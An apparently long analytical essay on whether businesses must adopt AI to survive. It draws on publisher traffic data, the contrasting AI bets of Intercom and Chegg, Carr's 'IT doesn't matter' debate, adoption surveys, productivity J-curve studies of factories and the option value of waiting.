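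Chatbots send publishers even fewer readers. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, tracked the browsing of American households and found that 5.4 percent of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1 percent of Google queries. Sites that depend on advertising got a smaller share of the visits from ChatGPT than of those from Google. Five to seven months after households started using ChatGPT, their conventional searches had fallen about 39 percent from their earlier average. This figure is less certain than the experiment's result, because households chose when to start.

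These losses have put some publishers, or at least parts of them, out of business. According to PPC Land, Bauer Media Group said in April 2026 that it would close its German digital subsidiary, which had 160 jobs, and named AI Overviews as one of three reasons. An advertising exchange found that health and education sites had lost the most and news sites had lost less.

News publishers also have problems that are much older than AI. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that after May 2024 they lost direct visits as well as visits from search. AI summaries can't easily explain why fewer readers type in a newspaper's address. At USA TODAY Co., a large American newspaper group, revenue fell 7.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, but 24/7 Wall St.'s *USA TODAY (TDAY) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes most of the fall to print and commercial work.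 Digital revenue held up better, and digital subscriptions grew. AI has probably hurt newspapers with subscribers much less than it has hurt free how-to sites.

### Outsourced customer service and IT

Companies that answer other firms' calls and messages have high cost exposure. They also have high revenue exposure, because a client can buy an AI agent and handle the calls and messages itself. In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. Shares in Teleperformance, a French company with about half a million staff, lost about a fifth of their value in a day.

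Teleperformance's sales still grew by 2.6 percent in 2024, excluding acquisitions. According to The Debrief's *Fighting for Your Company's Life*, Klarna stopped hiring for over a year, then began recruiting people again in 2025 because its chief executive thought quality had suffered.

The technology has become far more common since then. Fin, an AI agent for customer service, resolved more than two million conversations a week by April 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). If a person resolves about 250 a week, that is the work of 8,000 people. Many of them would have worked directly for Fin's clients rather than for outsourcers, so a single supplier of this size does not yet threaten the survival of an industry that employs millions. But there are several such suppliers, and they are growing fast.

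An outsourcer can keep a client by selling the AI itself, but its revenue will usually fall. Suppose it handles a million conversations at $4 each. If AI takes over 60 percent of them at $1 each, revenue falls 45 percent, from $4 million to $2.2 million. The outsourcer may still make a profit, with far fewer staff.

AI's effect on IT outsourcers is harder to determine. Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest, announced in July 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, 2 percent of its workforce. Its chief executive denied that AI was the reason and cited a skills mismatch. Clients had also been cutting their technology budgets since the pandemic boom ended.

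### The fall in software shares

Investors sold software shares heavily in early 2026, fearing that AI agents would do the work people used the software for, or write replacements for it. Software companies are only a comparison case here, but people often cite the sell-off as proof that firms that don't become AI companies are already dying.

A share price depends on the profits investors expect over many years. In a common simplified model, a company is worth its yearly profit divided by (r − g), where r is the return investors require and g is the growth they expect. With r at 10 percent and g at 6 percent, the company is worth 25 times its profit. If investors come to expect growth of only 2 percent, it is worth 12.5 times its profit, so its value halves even if it hasn't lost any customers.

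Figma, which makes software for designers, is an extreme example. Fortune (2026) reports that by February 2026 its shares had fallen by more than 80 percent, from over $140 to about $23. That month the company announced quarterly revenue of $303.8 million, up 40 percent from a year before, and growth was speeding up. Existing customers were spending 36 percent more. Part of the fall only reversed an earlier surge in the share price, since Figma had gone public at $33 the summer before.

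Results published since then differ widely from firm to firm. Fin's maker, then still called Intercom, had yearly recurring revenue of $400 million in April 2026 and was growing. Coursera and Udemy, which sell online courses, merged, and *Coursera Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Edgeman, 2026) reports that the combined company had third-quarter revenue of $377 million. This was 94 percent more than Coursera's revenue a year earlier, but about 3 percent less than the two firms' total for that earlier quarter. Demand from individual learners was weak. These results don't prove the investors wrong, because business customers often sign contracts for a year or more and revenue may fall later. But the share prices can't be counted as evidence that the firms have already failed.

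### Exposed firms that kept their customers

Coursera and Chegg both teach things that a chatbot can explain, but Coursera lost a little revenue while Chegg lost most of its revenue. A likely reason is that many of Coursera's customers want a certificate from a university or a well-known company. The law gives some firms stronger protection of the same kind. For example, a listed company must have a registered auditor sign its accounts, however well AI has checked them.

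Other customers pay for someone to take responsibility. H&R Block, which prepares Americans' tax returns, promises to pay the penalties if it makes a mistake. Its revenue was about $3.8 billion in the year to June 2025, roughly 4 percent more than the year before. Cheap tax software had been available for decades, so customers who were happy to do their own returns had mostly left before chatbots arrived.

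Private data can also protect a firm, as the editors' notes may protect Thomson Reuters. Reddit's posts are public, but AI companies want the new ones its users keep adding. Reddit earned $36 million from licensing data in one quarter, compared with $549 million from advertising, according to PPC Land. Google's summaries also link to Reddit often. Reddit communities received more comments after the summaries appeared, according to a study by Zhang and colleagues that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite, whereas visits to Wikipedia fell.

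### The same bet at Intercom and Chegg

Intercom sold software that companies' support staff used to answer customers, and it charged per user. An AI that answered customers itself would reduce the number of users Intercom could charge for. In 2022 its co-founder Eoghan McCabe returned as chief executive, and the company committed more than $100 million to AI, according to the timeline published by Fin. In March 2023 it introduced Fin, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and charged 99 cents for each conversation Fin resolved. According to The Debrief, few bets are riskier than a product that competes with a company's own way of earning money.

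The bet paid off. Sacra's *Intercom AI-native resolution pivot* estimates that revenue growth slowed to 10 percent in 2023 and recovered to 25 percent in 2024, when revenue reached $343 million. By April 2026 Fin alone brought in more than $100 million a year. That left at most $300 million for everything else, so the older products were probably shrinking, and Intercom would have been in trouble without Fin. *Intercom Rebrands to Fin as AI Agent Becomes the Core Business* (Fisher, 2026) reports that the company renamed itself Fin in May and kept the Intercom name for the help-desk software.

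In June, Salesforce (2026) announced that it would buy the company for about $3.6 billion. It had completed the purchase by September, according to *Salesforce closes Fin and weighs a $2bn Listen Labs deal* (Dina, 2026).

Chegg made a very similar move in April 2023, about five weeks after Intercom introduced Fin, when it announced CheggMate, a study assistant built on the same OpenAI model. It later developed its own models from its archive of questions and answers, and AI wrote a growing share of its solutions. Chegg was early to make AI products, but its revenue has fallen by almost three-quarters.

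The two firms' customers had different alternatives. A shop that wants AI to answer its customers must connect it to its help pages, past conversations and order records, and thousands of companies already kept many of these in Intercom. The alternative to using AI was often a person who cost several dollars per conversation. A student considering Chegg could paste a problem into ChatGPT for free. Chegg's assistant might have been somewhat better at chemistry, but few students would pay $15 a month for the difference. Chegg also needed Google to send it new students each term, while Intercom could offer Fin to its existing customers.

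Chegg has since turned to job-skills courses, which it called a $40 billion market in its results for 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue from these courses was 6 percent lower than a year earlier.

### Which firms the claim describes

The slogan accurately describes the danger to firms that sell standard information to people who can judge it themselves, don't need anyone to be accountable for it, and can get something similar free. Homework help and general reference sites fit this description, and routine translation and ordinary stock pictures probably do too. These firms can lose most of their sales within a few years.

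Nearly all of these firms could make an AI product, because anyone can rent a model and put it on a website, but it was rarely a good business. A reference site with a chatbot still has to persuade people to visit when Google and ChatGPT have already answered their questions. Chegg had money, engineers and a large archive but could not charge enough for an AI tutor. Like Kodak, it found that the replacement for its product was worth much less to it than the original.

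Moving to AI worked for Intercom because its customers needed more than a general chatbot's answers. Outsourcers may succeed the same way, since they know their clients' systems and have staff to handle difficult cases, but they will probably shrink. Stack Overflow found buyers for its archive and its private service without having to sell its own AI programmer.

The most exposed firms may do better to keep collecting cash from the old product and spend little on saving it. Chegg already does this in part with its homework help, and used the cash to pay off its debts.

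## Whether AI gives an advantage or only keeps a firm level

Chegg's customers could get a good substitute from a chatbot, but most firms sell things that AI can't supply by itself. For those firms, AI mainly affects how well and how cheaply they work. A firm has a *lasting advantage* if it can earn more than its rivals for years because they can't copy what it does. It has *competitive parity* if it only keeps up with them. A firm can survive without either. For example, a shop with a cheap lease can trail its rivals for decades and still pay its bills.

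AI vendors usually promise an advantage, whereas the slogan is about survival. The two claims need separate evidence, because a firm may have to adopt AI to stay in business even if it never gets ahead of its competitors.

### What makes an advantage last

The *resource-based view*, a school of strategy research, explains differences in profit by what firms own and know how to do. Jay Barney set out its best-known test in 1991. In short form, the test is that a resource gives a lasting advantage only if it is valuable, rare and hard to imitate. Mergenthaler's typefaces, which printers wanted and rivals took years to match, passed this test for about a century.

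David Wingate, Barclay Burns and Barney applied the test to AI in 2025, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why AI Will Not Provide Sustainable Competitive Advantage*. They concluded that AI is valuable but neither rare nor hard to imitate. Extra spending on computing brings smaller and smaller improvements, while small models that almost anyone can run keep catching up with older, larger ones. Researchers publish their algorithms, engineers change jobs, and universities are training more engineers. Private data is a firm's best defence against imitation, but they expect general models to need only a little of it to learn a new task, and think rivals could easily obtain that much.

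One of their examples is a group of start-ups selling AI therapists. They all build on similar models, so their products perform about the same. A start-up might lead for a while because it tested its product better, but the lasting winner would be one with another advantage, such as partnerships that bring in patients.

The argument is convincing for AI that a firm rents, but Wingate and colleagues overstate it when they claim that every serious technical advance ends up equally accessible to every company. They count chip factories among these advances, yet the Taiwanese company TSMC still makes most of the world's advanced chips, and very few companies could build a factory like its best ones. They also expect human creativity to set firms apart because AI struggles to go beyond its training data. AI's mathematical discoveries in 2026 have made that claim outdated. This does little to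 weaken the main argument, since every rival could rent the creative AI too, but it means a firm probably shouldn't count on human creativity alone to keep it ahead.

According to Barney and Reeves, AI is more likely to remove an advantage than to create one. A consultancy that won clients with well-written reports may lose its edge when its rivals start writing with AI. However, they think AI may increase the value of an advantage if rivals can't use AI to copy it. A hotel on the best beach in town can use the same pricing software as its neighbours and still earn more from it.

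### Nicholas Carr's argument about computers

*IT doesn't matter, part 1* (Carr, 2003) made much the same case about information technology two decades earlier. It argued that a resource gives an advantage because it is scarce. Railways and electricity had briefly helped the firms that used them first, until everyone had them. IT rose from less than 5 percent of American companies' capital spending in 1965 to nearly 50 percent by the end of the 1990s, and executives assumed that anything so powerful and widespread must also be strategically important. Carr concluded that the main functions of IT had instead become costs that "must be paid by all but provide distinction to none".

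*Does IT Matter to Higher Education?* (McCredie, 2003) reports that the *Harvard Business Review* printed more than a dozen letters about Carr's article the month after publishing it. Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, called the argument "hogwash". Carr kept a log of the replies under the title *IT Doesn't Matter*. He remarked that vendors and consultants were angry, while most of the IT executives he heard from were interested and largely agreed. One software executive told *Fortune* that customers were using his product to set themselves apart, and that he had just sold it to several of America's hundred largest companies. Carr wondered how the product could set any of them apart from the others.

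Michael Schrage made a better objection in CIO's *Why IT Really Does Matter*. He argued that once everyone has the same technology, the quality of management matters even more. A Microsoft executive made a similar point by saying that he could buy golf clubs, but he wasn't Tiger Woods. Carr accepted that companies could gain an edge from how they used information, and said the same was true of electricity, so he and Schrage disagreed less than it seemed. The study of British workplaces under American owners supports the view they shared, because those workplaces got more out of computers that anyone could buy.

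*Much ado about IT*, a reply in a management journal, objected to the comparison with railways and electricity, arguing that IT is more versatile and keeps changing. Each big improvement gives quick firms another short lead, so a well-managed firm could be ahead most of the time even though no single lead lasts. In 2008 Andrew McAfee and Erik Brynjolfsson reported that the gap between leading and lagging American firms had widened since the mid-1990s, especially in industries that spent heavily on IT. This suggests that IT did not simply make competing firms more equal.

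*Does Nick Carr Matter?*, a review in strategy+business, judged Carr's later book "flawed — but right", which seems fair. Carr was right that a firm can't buy a lasting advantage from a supplier who sells the same thing to its rivals, but firms still used what they bought very differently. AI is improving faster than IT did in 2003, so both points probably apply to it.

### Data, learning and execution

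*Competing in the Age of AI* (2020), by Harvard professors Iansiti and Lakhani, makes the main case that AI can give a lasting advantage. It argues that a firm built around data and AI escapes the usual limits on growth. A traditional bank needs more loan officers and managers as it makes more loans, and eventually becomes unwieldy. Ant, a Chinese payments and lending company, uses software to approve loans, so each extra customer costs it very little. Each one also supplies data that improves the software's predictions and helps Ant attract more customers. *Data-centric business*, a Harvard Business School podcast with Iansiti, concludes that traditional firms can't "bolt on" AI and expect to compete.

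If this loop is strong, the leader's advantage grows and late starters can't catch up, as the slogan's fifth premise requires. But more data usually helps less and less. Suppose a lender's error rate falls with the square root of the number of past loans. A bank with 10,000 loans makes errors on 5 percent of applications, and a rival with 40,000 makes errors on 2.5 percent. When both have a hundred times as many loans, their error rates are 0.5 and 0.25 percent. The rival still has four times the data, but its lead has shrunk from 2.5 percentage points to 0.25, a difference borrowers may not notice.

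How quickly the lead shrinks depends on the product, as the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright pointed out in 2020. A smart thermostat learns a household's habits in a few days, so a maker with millions of users gains little from the extra data. A system that warns drivers of collisions can keep learning from rare situations for years. General AI models shrink the lead further, because a newcomer can rent a model that already reads contracts or answers customers well. Iansiti and Lakhani's best examples are digital or financial firms, such as Airbnb, Amazon and Ant. A plumbing contractor that has repaired 10,000 boilers may diagnose faults a little faster, but it still needs another plumber and another van to grow.

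Other writers expect the advantage to come from how well a firm uses AI. Costa, Aparício and Aparício (2026), in *Democratizing Generative AI for Sustainable Competitive Advantage*, argue that rivals can copy a tool much more easily than the habits, training and unwritten knowledge that help employees use it well. They offer this as a theory for others to test and have no data of their own.

*From the firm- to the application-level* describes a case that fits both arguments. In 2025 the accounting and consulting firm KPMG bought an AI assistant from the software company SAP and gave it 200,000 pages of notes from earlier projects moving clients to new software. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about 90 minutes a day. The archive is a complementary asset because competitors can buy the same assistant but not KPMG's notes. Choosing which documents to include also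 took skill.

### Why parity can be compulsory

Even if AI gives no firm an advantage, a firm may have to adopt it. Suppose ten similar firms charge $100 for a job that costs them $90. AI saves them $6 a job, after the cost of the AI, and competition eventually pushes the price down to $94. A firm without AI would then make $4 a job, while the others would still make $10.

| | Price | Profit of a firm with AI | Profit of a firm without AI |
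|---|---|---|---|
| No firm has adopted AI | $100 | – | $10 |
| One firm has, and prices haven't changed | $100 | $16 | $10 |
| Nine firms have, and prices have fallen | $94 | $10 | $4 |

The first adopter does well until the others follow. Then all nine are back to a profit of $10 a job, and customers keep the saving. The firm that did not adopt AI has lost 60 percent of its profit. If its original profit had been only $5 a job, it would now lose $1 on every job.

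Barney told the University of Utah that "all firms will have to respond to AI" and that AI won't be a source of advantage. These claims are consistent because a firm may need AI just to keep up with its competitors. *From the firm- to the application-level* describes this kind of adoption as defensive. For example, a retailer that subscribes to a standard recommendation service gets nothing that its competitors don't have, but it avoids falling behind.

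The pressure is weaker where pass-through is low. A firm can also reach parity by saving $6 on something else, such as materials.

How much a firm must change depends on how its rivals got their saving from AI. It can buy the same tool they did, but that won't be enough if they also had to reorganise. It therefore matters how many firms use AI, and how deeply.

### How many firms use AI

The most representative American figures come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which included extra questions about AI from November 2025 to January 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses the responses. Other surveys give much higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares several of them, and *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) adds figures from the consultancy McKinsey and from Ramp, which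 provides corporate cards and spending software.

| Source | Date | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | American firms using AI in a business function | 18% |
| Census Bureau | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | The same, weighted by employment | 32% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Nov 2025 | Share of American workers whose firm has adopted AI, according to executives | 78% |
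| Ramp | Sept 2026 | Ramp's American business customers that paid for AI that month | 55.9% |
| McKinsey | May–June 2026 | Respondents in 97 countries whose organisation regularly uses AI | Nearly 90% |

Weighting by employment gives a higher rate of AI use than counting firms because large firms use AI more. If a town has nine shops with five workers each and one factory with 500, and only the factory uses AI, then 10 percent of the town's firms use AI but 92 percent of its workers are employed by a firm that uses it. In the United States, firms with at least 250 employees are less than 1 percent of all firms but employ 56 percent of workers.

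Allen thinks differences in the mix of firms explain much of the gap between 18 and 78 percent. But weighting the Census figure by employment raises it only to 32 percent, so most of the gap must have other causes, and Allen suggests several. The Census survey used to ask only about AI in "producing goods or services", and people who remember that wording may still leave out minor uses. Some respondents don't know what their colleagues use. Senior executives may also feel pressure to say their firm has adopted AI.

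Ramp's data records payments, so it doesn't depend on what people say. However, its customers aren't typical of American businesses. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out that the data misses free tools and AI features inside other software. A firm may also pay for a subscription that hardly anyone uses. McKinsey's respondents work for unusually large organisations, over a third of them with more than $1 billion in revenue. The Census survey is the best guide for a question about "every firm".

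The Census Bureau's figures for AI use have risen since. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six surveys up to 4 October 2026. AI use was 40.7 percent among firms with at least 250 employees, up from around 30 percent in February. It was 33.5 percent among firms with 100 to 249 employees, 27.9 percent among those with 50 to 99, and between 21 and 24 percent in every smaller group. Later figures may not be comparable, because since 19 October the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence", as a presidential order requires.

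Industry matters at least as much as size. In the period ending 3 May 2026, about 40 percent of firms in the information sector used AI, compared with 34 percent in finance and insurance and about 14 percent in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

Most firms that use AI don't use it for much. Bonney and colleagues found that 57 percent of them used it in three or fewer business functions, most often in sales and marketing. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports from the same set of questions that 64 percent had changed nothing about the business in order to use AI. Only 15 percent had built new workflows, which was less than 3 percent of all firms at the start of 2026. In most trades, a firm could therefore match its typical rival by buying a few tools or doing nothing.

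### What executives report

Most executives had noticed little effect from AI by then. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, in cooperation with central banks, about the previous three years and the next three. Although 69 percent of the firms used AI, more than 90 percent of executives reported no effect on employment and 89 percent reported none on sales per employee. The NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026) reports an average productivity gain of 0.29 percent.

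Sales per employee don't always reflect a gain from AI. In the example with ten firms, the nine adopters do the same work for $94 instead of $100, so their sales per employee fall unless they also cut staff. But hardly any executives reported a change in employment either, so the simplest explanation is that AI had not yet changed much at their firms. The executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

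They expected more over the next three years, with productivity rising 1.4 percent and employment falling 0.7 percent. They answered between November 2025 and January 2026, before most of this year's better models came out, so these forecasts may well be too low. Even a gain several times as large as they expected would be small compared with the savings that put the illustrative call-centre contractor in danger, though an average can conceal such firms.

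In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37 percent of respondents credited AI with some improvement in operating profit, though they had to guess what profit would have been without it. Firms' reasons for adopting AI have not reliably predicted results either. TechInformed (2026) reports that the Bureau of Economic Analysis, a federal statistics agency, compared early adopters' reasons with what later happened in their industries and found no consistent match.

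### Better firms adopt earlier

Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI in more functions and tasks reported better business performance. AI may not be the cause, because successful firms may simply have more money and better managers to put it to use.

There is good evidence that firms that adopted AI already differed from those that did not. Chatterji and colleagues compared about 400 listed American companies that had bought ChatGPT's main business version with nearly 12,000 that had not. In 2024 the median buyer had revenue of $2.3 billion and 2,934 employees, while the median non-buyer had $210 million and 424 employees. Buyers had also spent more per employee on management, sales and other overheads by 2021, the year before ChatGPT was released. This difference was smaller and less certain when the researchers left out technology and research-heavy industries. They warn that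 none of these comparisons shows what ChatGPT did for the buyers.

Such differences can make AI appear to help firms survive when it has no effect. Suppose there are 500 well-run firms, of which 4 percent close each year, and 500 badly run ones, of which 12 percent close. AI doesn't change any firm's chance of closing, but 300 of the well-run firms adopt it and only 100 of the badly run ones do. Then 24 of the 400 adopters close, or 6 percent, compared with 56 of the 600 non-adopters, or 9.3 percent. Firms without AI are over 50 percent more likely to close, but only because more of them are badly run.

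The bias can also make AI look less useful than it is. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that, among America's largest listed companies, deeper use of AI was not consistently associated with higher revenue per employee. One explanation it offers is that, outside the technology sector, firms with less productive staff may find AI more attractive.

### Attempts to find the cause

*Mapping AI into Production*, an experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups, provides the best causal evidence. The researchers told a randomly chosen group of the start-ups how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. This group found 44 percent more uses for AI than the rest, was 18 percent more likely to win paying customers and had 1.9 times the revenue. Yet it wanted no more staff than the rest, and 39.5 percent less outside investment. The most successful tenth of start-ups gained the most.

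The experiment strongly supports the argument about execution because it changed what the firms knew about using AI, not which tools they could buy. It also suggests that the lead may not last. If researchers can pass on the lesson by describing what other firms did, rivals can learn it too. A start-up can reorganise in weeks because it has few customers and habits to disturb, but an incumbent may gain much less or take much longer.

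In another experiment, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave some small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser (*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*). It had no effect on average, because owners who were already doing well gained and those who were struggling did worse. AI that is available to everyone can therefore widen the gap between stronger and weaker firms.

For established companies, researchers have to rely on statistical comparisons. In *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, Rice and Guerrini (2026) used an AI model to search listed companies' earnings calls. They counted a company as an adopter once it had described using or investing in AI on two calls in a row. They then paired 1,296 adopters with companies in the same sector that had never adopted AI, matching them on earlier size, growth, profit margins and other measures.

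Before ChatGPT's release, adopters' revenue grew about 1.8 percentage points a year more slowly than the matched companies' revenue, but afterwards this gap disappeared. Adopters' employment grew 0.7 points more slowly, and their revenue per employee grew 1.6 points faster, though this last difference could be due to chance. Rice and Guerrini acknowledge that companies may talk about AI without using it much, and that a company planning to cut jobs anyway might adopt AI at the same time.

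Some older evidence favours firms that build their own AI. *From the firm- to the application-level* reviews 44 studies of AI in firms, including one by Calvino and Fontanelli of French firms in 2018. Firms that developed AI were still more productive after the researchers adjusted for what kinds of firms chose to do so, but firms that bought it were not. Nobody could rent a capable general model then, so the result may no longer hold. In another of the studies, Aldasoro and colleagues estimated that AI raised output per worker by about 4 percent at European firms between 2019 and 2024, with most of the gain at large firms.

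These estimates suggest that AI is starting to make some firms moderately more productive, and that the gain depends heavily on how they use it. A 4 percent gain matters most in industries with thin profit margins.

### Whether adoption keeps firms open

None of these findings concerns survival. Only one of the 44 studies in that review, by Lu, Phillips and Yang (2024), looked at whether firms closed. It covered Chinese firms between 2010 and 2020 and found that exposure to AI was associated with a lower risk of closing, mainly for larger firms, and with more concentrated industries. This gives the slogan some support, but the data ends two years before ChatGPT, and the study measured how exposed firms were to AI, not whether they had reorganised around it.

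No study seems to have compared closure rates between firms that have bought AI since 2022 and similar firms that have not. There is therefore no direct evidence that firms without AI are going under, or that they are safe. The closest measure to survival in Rice and Guerrini is debt relative to assets, which hardly differed between adopters and the matched companies after ChatGPT's release. Studies of performance can mislead about survival because a firm bankrupted by an expensive AI project may drop out of the data, making the remaining adopters look more successful than adopters as a whole.

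It is feasible to study whether firms that use AI are less likely to close. If a fifth of firms use AI and about 8 percent of all firms close in a year, researchers would need to follow about 36,000 firms for a year to have a good chance of detecting a difference of one percentage point in closure rates between users and non-users. About 20,000 firms answer each fortnightly Census Bureau survey, and the bureau covers its whole sample over six surveys, so it should have answers from well over 100,000 firms. It also records which firms close. Researchers with access to both sets of records could compare firms of the same trade, age, size and earlier growth, though they would still have to allow for differences in management.

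## When to move, and what waiting costs

A firm may eventually have to match its rivals' use of AI, but not necessarily this year. The slogan's fifth premise is that firms that wait cannot catch up. The historical evidence for this is mixed. Early car makers lasted longer than late ones, but British factories electrified later than American ones and still reached about the same level. With AI, whether a firm can wait and still catch up depends largely on how long it needs to reorganise and whether it can withstand the disruption.

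### Why productivity falls first

Installing AI usually takes less time than making the changes needed to profit from it, such as writing new procedures, retraining staff and dividing work differently. Those changes also take up time that employees would otherwise spend serving customers.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains how this affects productivity figures. In one example, a company wants its customers to order online. While its staff build the system, they produce less of what the company sells. The company ends up with new routines and customers who know how to use the website, but its balance sheet shows neither.

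In simple form, the usual measure is

measured productivity = output sold / inputs counted

It omits the value of the new routines from output while staff are creating them, and omits them from inputs once the firm is using them. Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 of services a year, and ten of them spend a year redesigning the work. If the redesign is worth what it costs, the figures look like this:

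| | Output sold | Measured output per employee | Value of the redesign work | Output per employee, with the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10.0 million | $100,000 | – | $100,000 |
| During the redesign | $9.0 million | $90,000 | $1.0 million | $100,000 |
| Afterwards | $10.8 million | $108,000 | – | $108,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 10 percent and then rises to 8 percent above its old level, which gives the curve its J shape. The measure is too low during the fall because ten people are building the new process, which isn't counted as output. It is too high after the rise because the new process helps produce the output but isn't counted as an input.

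For a whole economy, Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive a similar result for growth. Official productivity growth falls short of the true rate by

h × s × (i − k)

where h is the hidden spending that accompanies each visible dollar of investment in the technology, s is the visible investment as a share of output, i is the yearly growth of that investment, and k is the yearly growth of the capital stock. If h is 2, s is 1 percent, i is 40 percent and k is 20 percent, official growth is 0.4 percentage points too low. If i later drops to 5 percent while k is 15 percent, official growth is 0.2 points too high. In the published version (2021), they estimated that by the end of 2017 American productivity was 15.9 percent higher than the official level, once they had counted the hidden investment that went with computers and software.

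Part of the dip is only a matter of accounting, but a firm can still run out of money during it. If the firm in the table has costs of $9.5 million a year, its $500,000 profit becomes a $500,000 loss during the redesign. It then needs 15 months of higher output to make up the $1 million of lost sales.

The model also contains a good argument for starting early. Brynjolfsson and colleagues assume that investment costs more the faster a firm makes it, so a latecomer would have to pay much more to copy years of a rival's work in a few months. If each year's cost is proportional to the square of the amount of change made that year, a reorganisation that costs $1 million over four years would cost $2 million over two.

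### AI in American factories

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), McElheran, Yang and colleagues looked for the J-curve in individual businesses, using data they helped the Census Bureau collect. One dataset covered about 28,500 factories in 2021, and the other followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012. The AI, all of which predated ChatGPT, was mostly machinery and software that inspects products with cameras, schedules maintenance or forecasts sales. A companion article, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (2026), reports that only 22.8 percent of plants used any AI in 2021.

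McElheran and colleagues estimated the effect on productivity of a one-standard-deviation increase in a business's AI use, roughly the difference between a typical user and a noticeably heavier one. Among otherwise similar factories in 2021, the heavier users were 1.33 percent less productive. Firms that adopted more AI between 2012 and 2017 became about 2 percent less productive than they would otherwise have been.

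A third method gave a productivity loss of 44 percent, which people are likely to quote out of context. It compares plants whose managers said a lack of AI expertise was holding them back with plants whose managers didn't. The second group used slightly more AI, and the researchers assume that expertise affects productivity only through the use of AI. The result applies only to plants that adopted AI because they had the expertise, about 3 percent of the sample. These plants were much less likely than average to keep their information in digital form. The estimate is also very imprecise, with a margin of error from about 13 to 65 percent. The result is a warning to firms that adopt AI before they have usable records, but the typical loss was probably much closer to 2 percent.

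The losses were partly real and partly a matter of accounting. By the third method, plants that adopted AI had more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. Plants open for at least 25 years did far worse than young ones, which showed no clear loss. Many of the old plants had dropped routines that had served them well, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor workers and making sure everyone knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues calculate that dropping these routines explains about half of the old plants' loss. A firm could avoid some of the damage by keeping such routines until it knows the AI can replace them.

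Between 2017 and 2021, employment at firms that had used more AI at the start grew by about 0.8 percentage points more than at other firms, revenue by 0.5 points more and output per worker by 0.3 points more. The benefit depended heavily on the firm's age. The table applies the published estimates to firms of four ages.

| Age of firm | Effect of more AI on productivity, 2012–2017 | Effect on revenue growth over the four years 2017–2021 |
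|---|---|---|
| 5 years | +3.0% | +1.9 points |
| 15 years | −0.4% | +0.9 points |
| 25 years (about the average) | −2.0% | +0.4 points |
| 40 years | −3.4% | 0 |

These results should make an old firm wary of advice to start at once. On average, early adopters lost about 2 percent of their productivity and then gained 0.3 percent on other firms over the next four years, so most of them had probably not made up the loss by 2021. McElheran and colleagues could not tell when the gains would exceed the losses. They also warn that the growth figures are probably too favourable, partly because they exclude firms that closed.

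Firms that put more emphasis on new products and new markets lost about 1 percent instead of 2.5. This may be because they could use the new system to produce more, while firms that only wanted to cut costs had to recover the whole expense from their existing sales.

Office AI may cause a smaller dip, since a firm can try a chatbot without stopping a production line. The researchers also expect early losses to shrink as the technology matures and more people learn to use it, which is a reason to wait, especially for an old firm whose current routines work well.

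### Waiting as an option

A firm that can reorganise now or later has something like a financial option, the right to invest without the obligation. By waiting, it gets cheaper and better tools, can learn from other firms' expensive mistakes, and finds out whether it needs the change at all. In the 2021 factory survey, 43 percent of managers said that cost had kept them from using AI or delayed it, and 28 percent said they had no use for it. Both are sound reasons to wait, as long as the firm periodically checks whether they still hold.

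A firm that waits misses the savings it could have made in the meantime and learns less about what works in its own business. It may also lose customers, some of whom won't come back.

Whether a firm should wait depends on how long its reorganisation will take. Suppose a company processes claims for insurers. Its biggest client will invite new bids in three years, and the company expects to lose the contract, worth $600,000 in profit, unless it has finished reorganising by then. The reorganisation would cost $1 million if it started today or $700,000 if it started in a year, and would save $100,000 a year once finished.

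| Effect of waiting a year | Reorganisation takes one year | Reorganisation takes three years |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper reorganisation | +$300,000 | +$300,000 |
| A year's savings missed | −$100,000 | −$100,000 |
| Contract lost | 0 | −$600,000 |
| Total | +$200,000 | −$400,000 |

If the work takes one year, the company can wait and still finish a year before the bidding. If it takes three, the company has to start today, even though the tools will be better and cheaper next year. The AI, the client and the rivals are the same in both columns.

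Few firms know when they will need to be ready. Suppose the company that needs three years thinks it might keep the contract anyway. By waiting, it is sure to gain $200,000 but risks losing $600,000, so waiting pays on average if the chance of losing the contract is below one in three. A company that would go bankrupt without the contract should accept a much lower risk.

A company with several sites can begin at one instead of reorganising the whole firm at once. McElheran and colleagues found that plants were more productive when other plants in the same company used AI. Their estimate of about 40 percent is too large to take at face value, but it makes sense that a second plant would benefit from what the company learned at the first.

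### Moving too fast

Klarna's return to human customer service is the most familiar example of a company moving too fast, but retellings have exaggerated it. Chum (2026) has the Polish headline *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* ("Klarna laid off 700 employees"). A footnote in the factory study describes a company that replaced large numbers of employees with chatbots and then had to hire them back. Klarna's figure of 700 measured how much work its assistant did, not layoffs, and many of the people who had been doing that work worked for outside contractors.

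Klarna reversed only part of the change. It found that complicated cases needed human experts, according to Chum, but it kept the assistant for routine questions. In November 2025, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than before the reversal.

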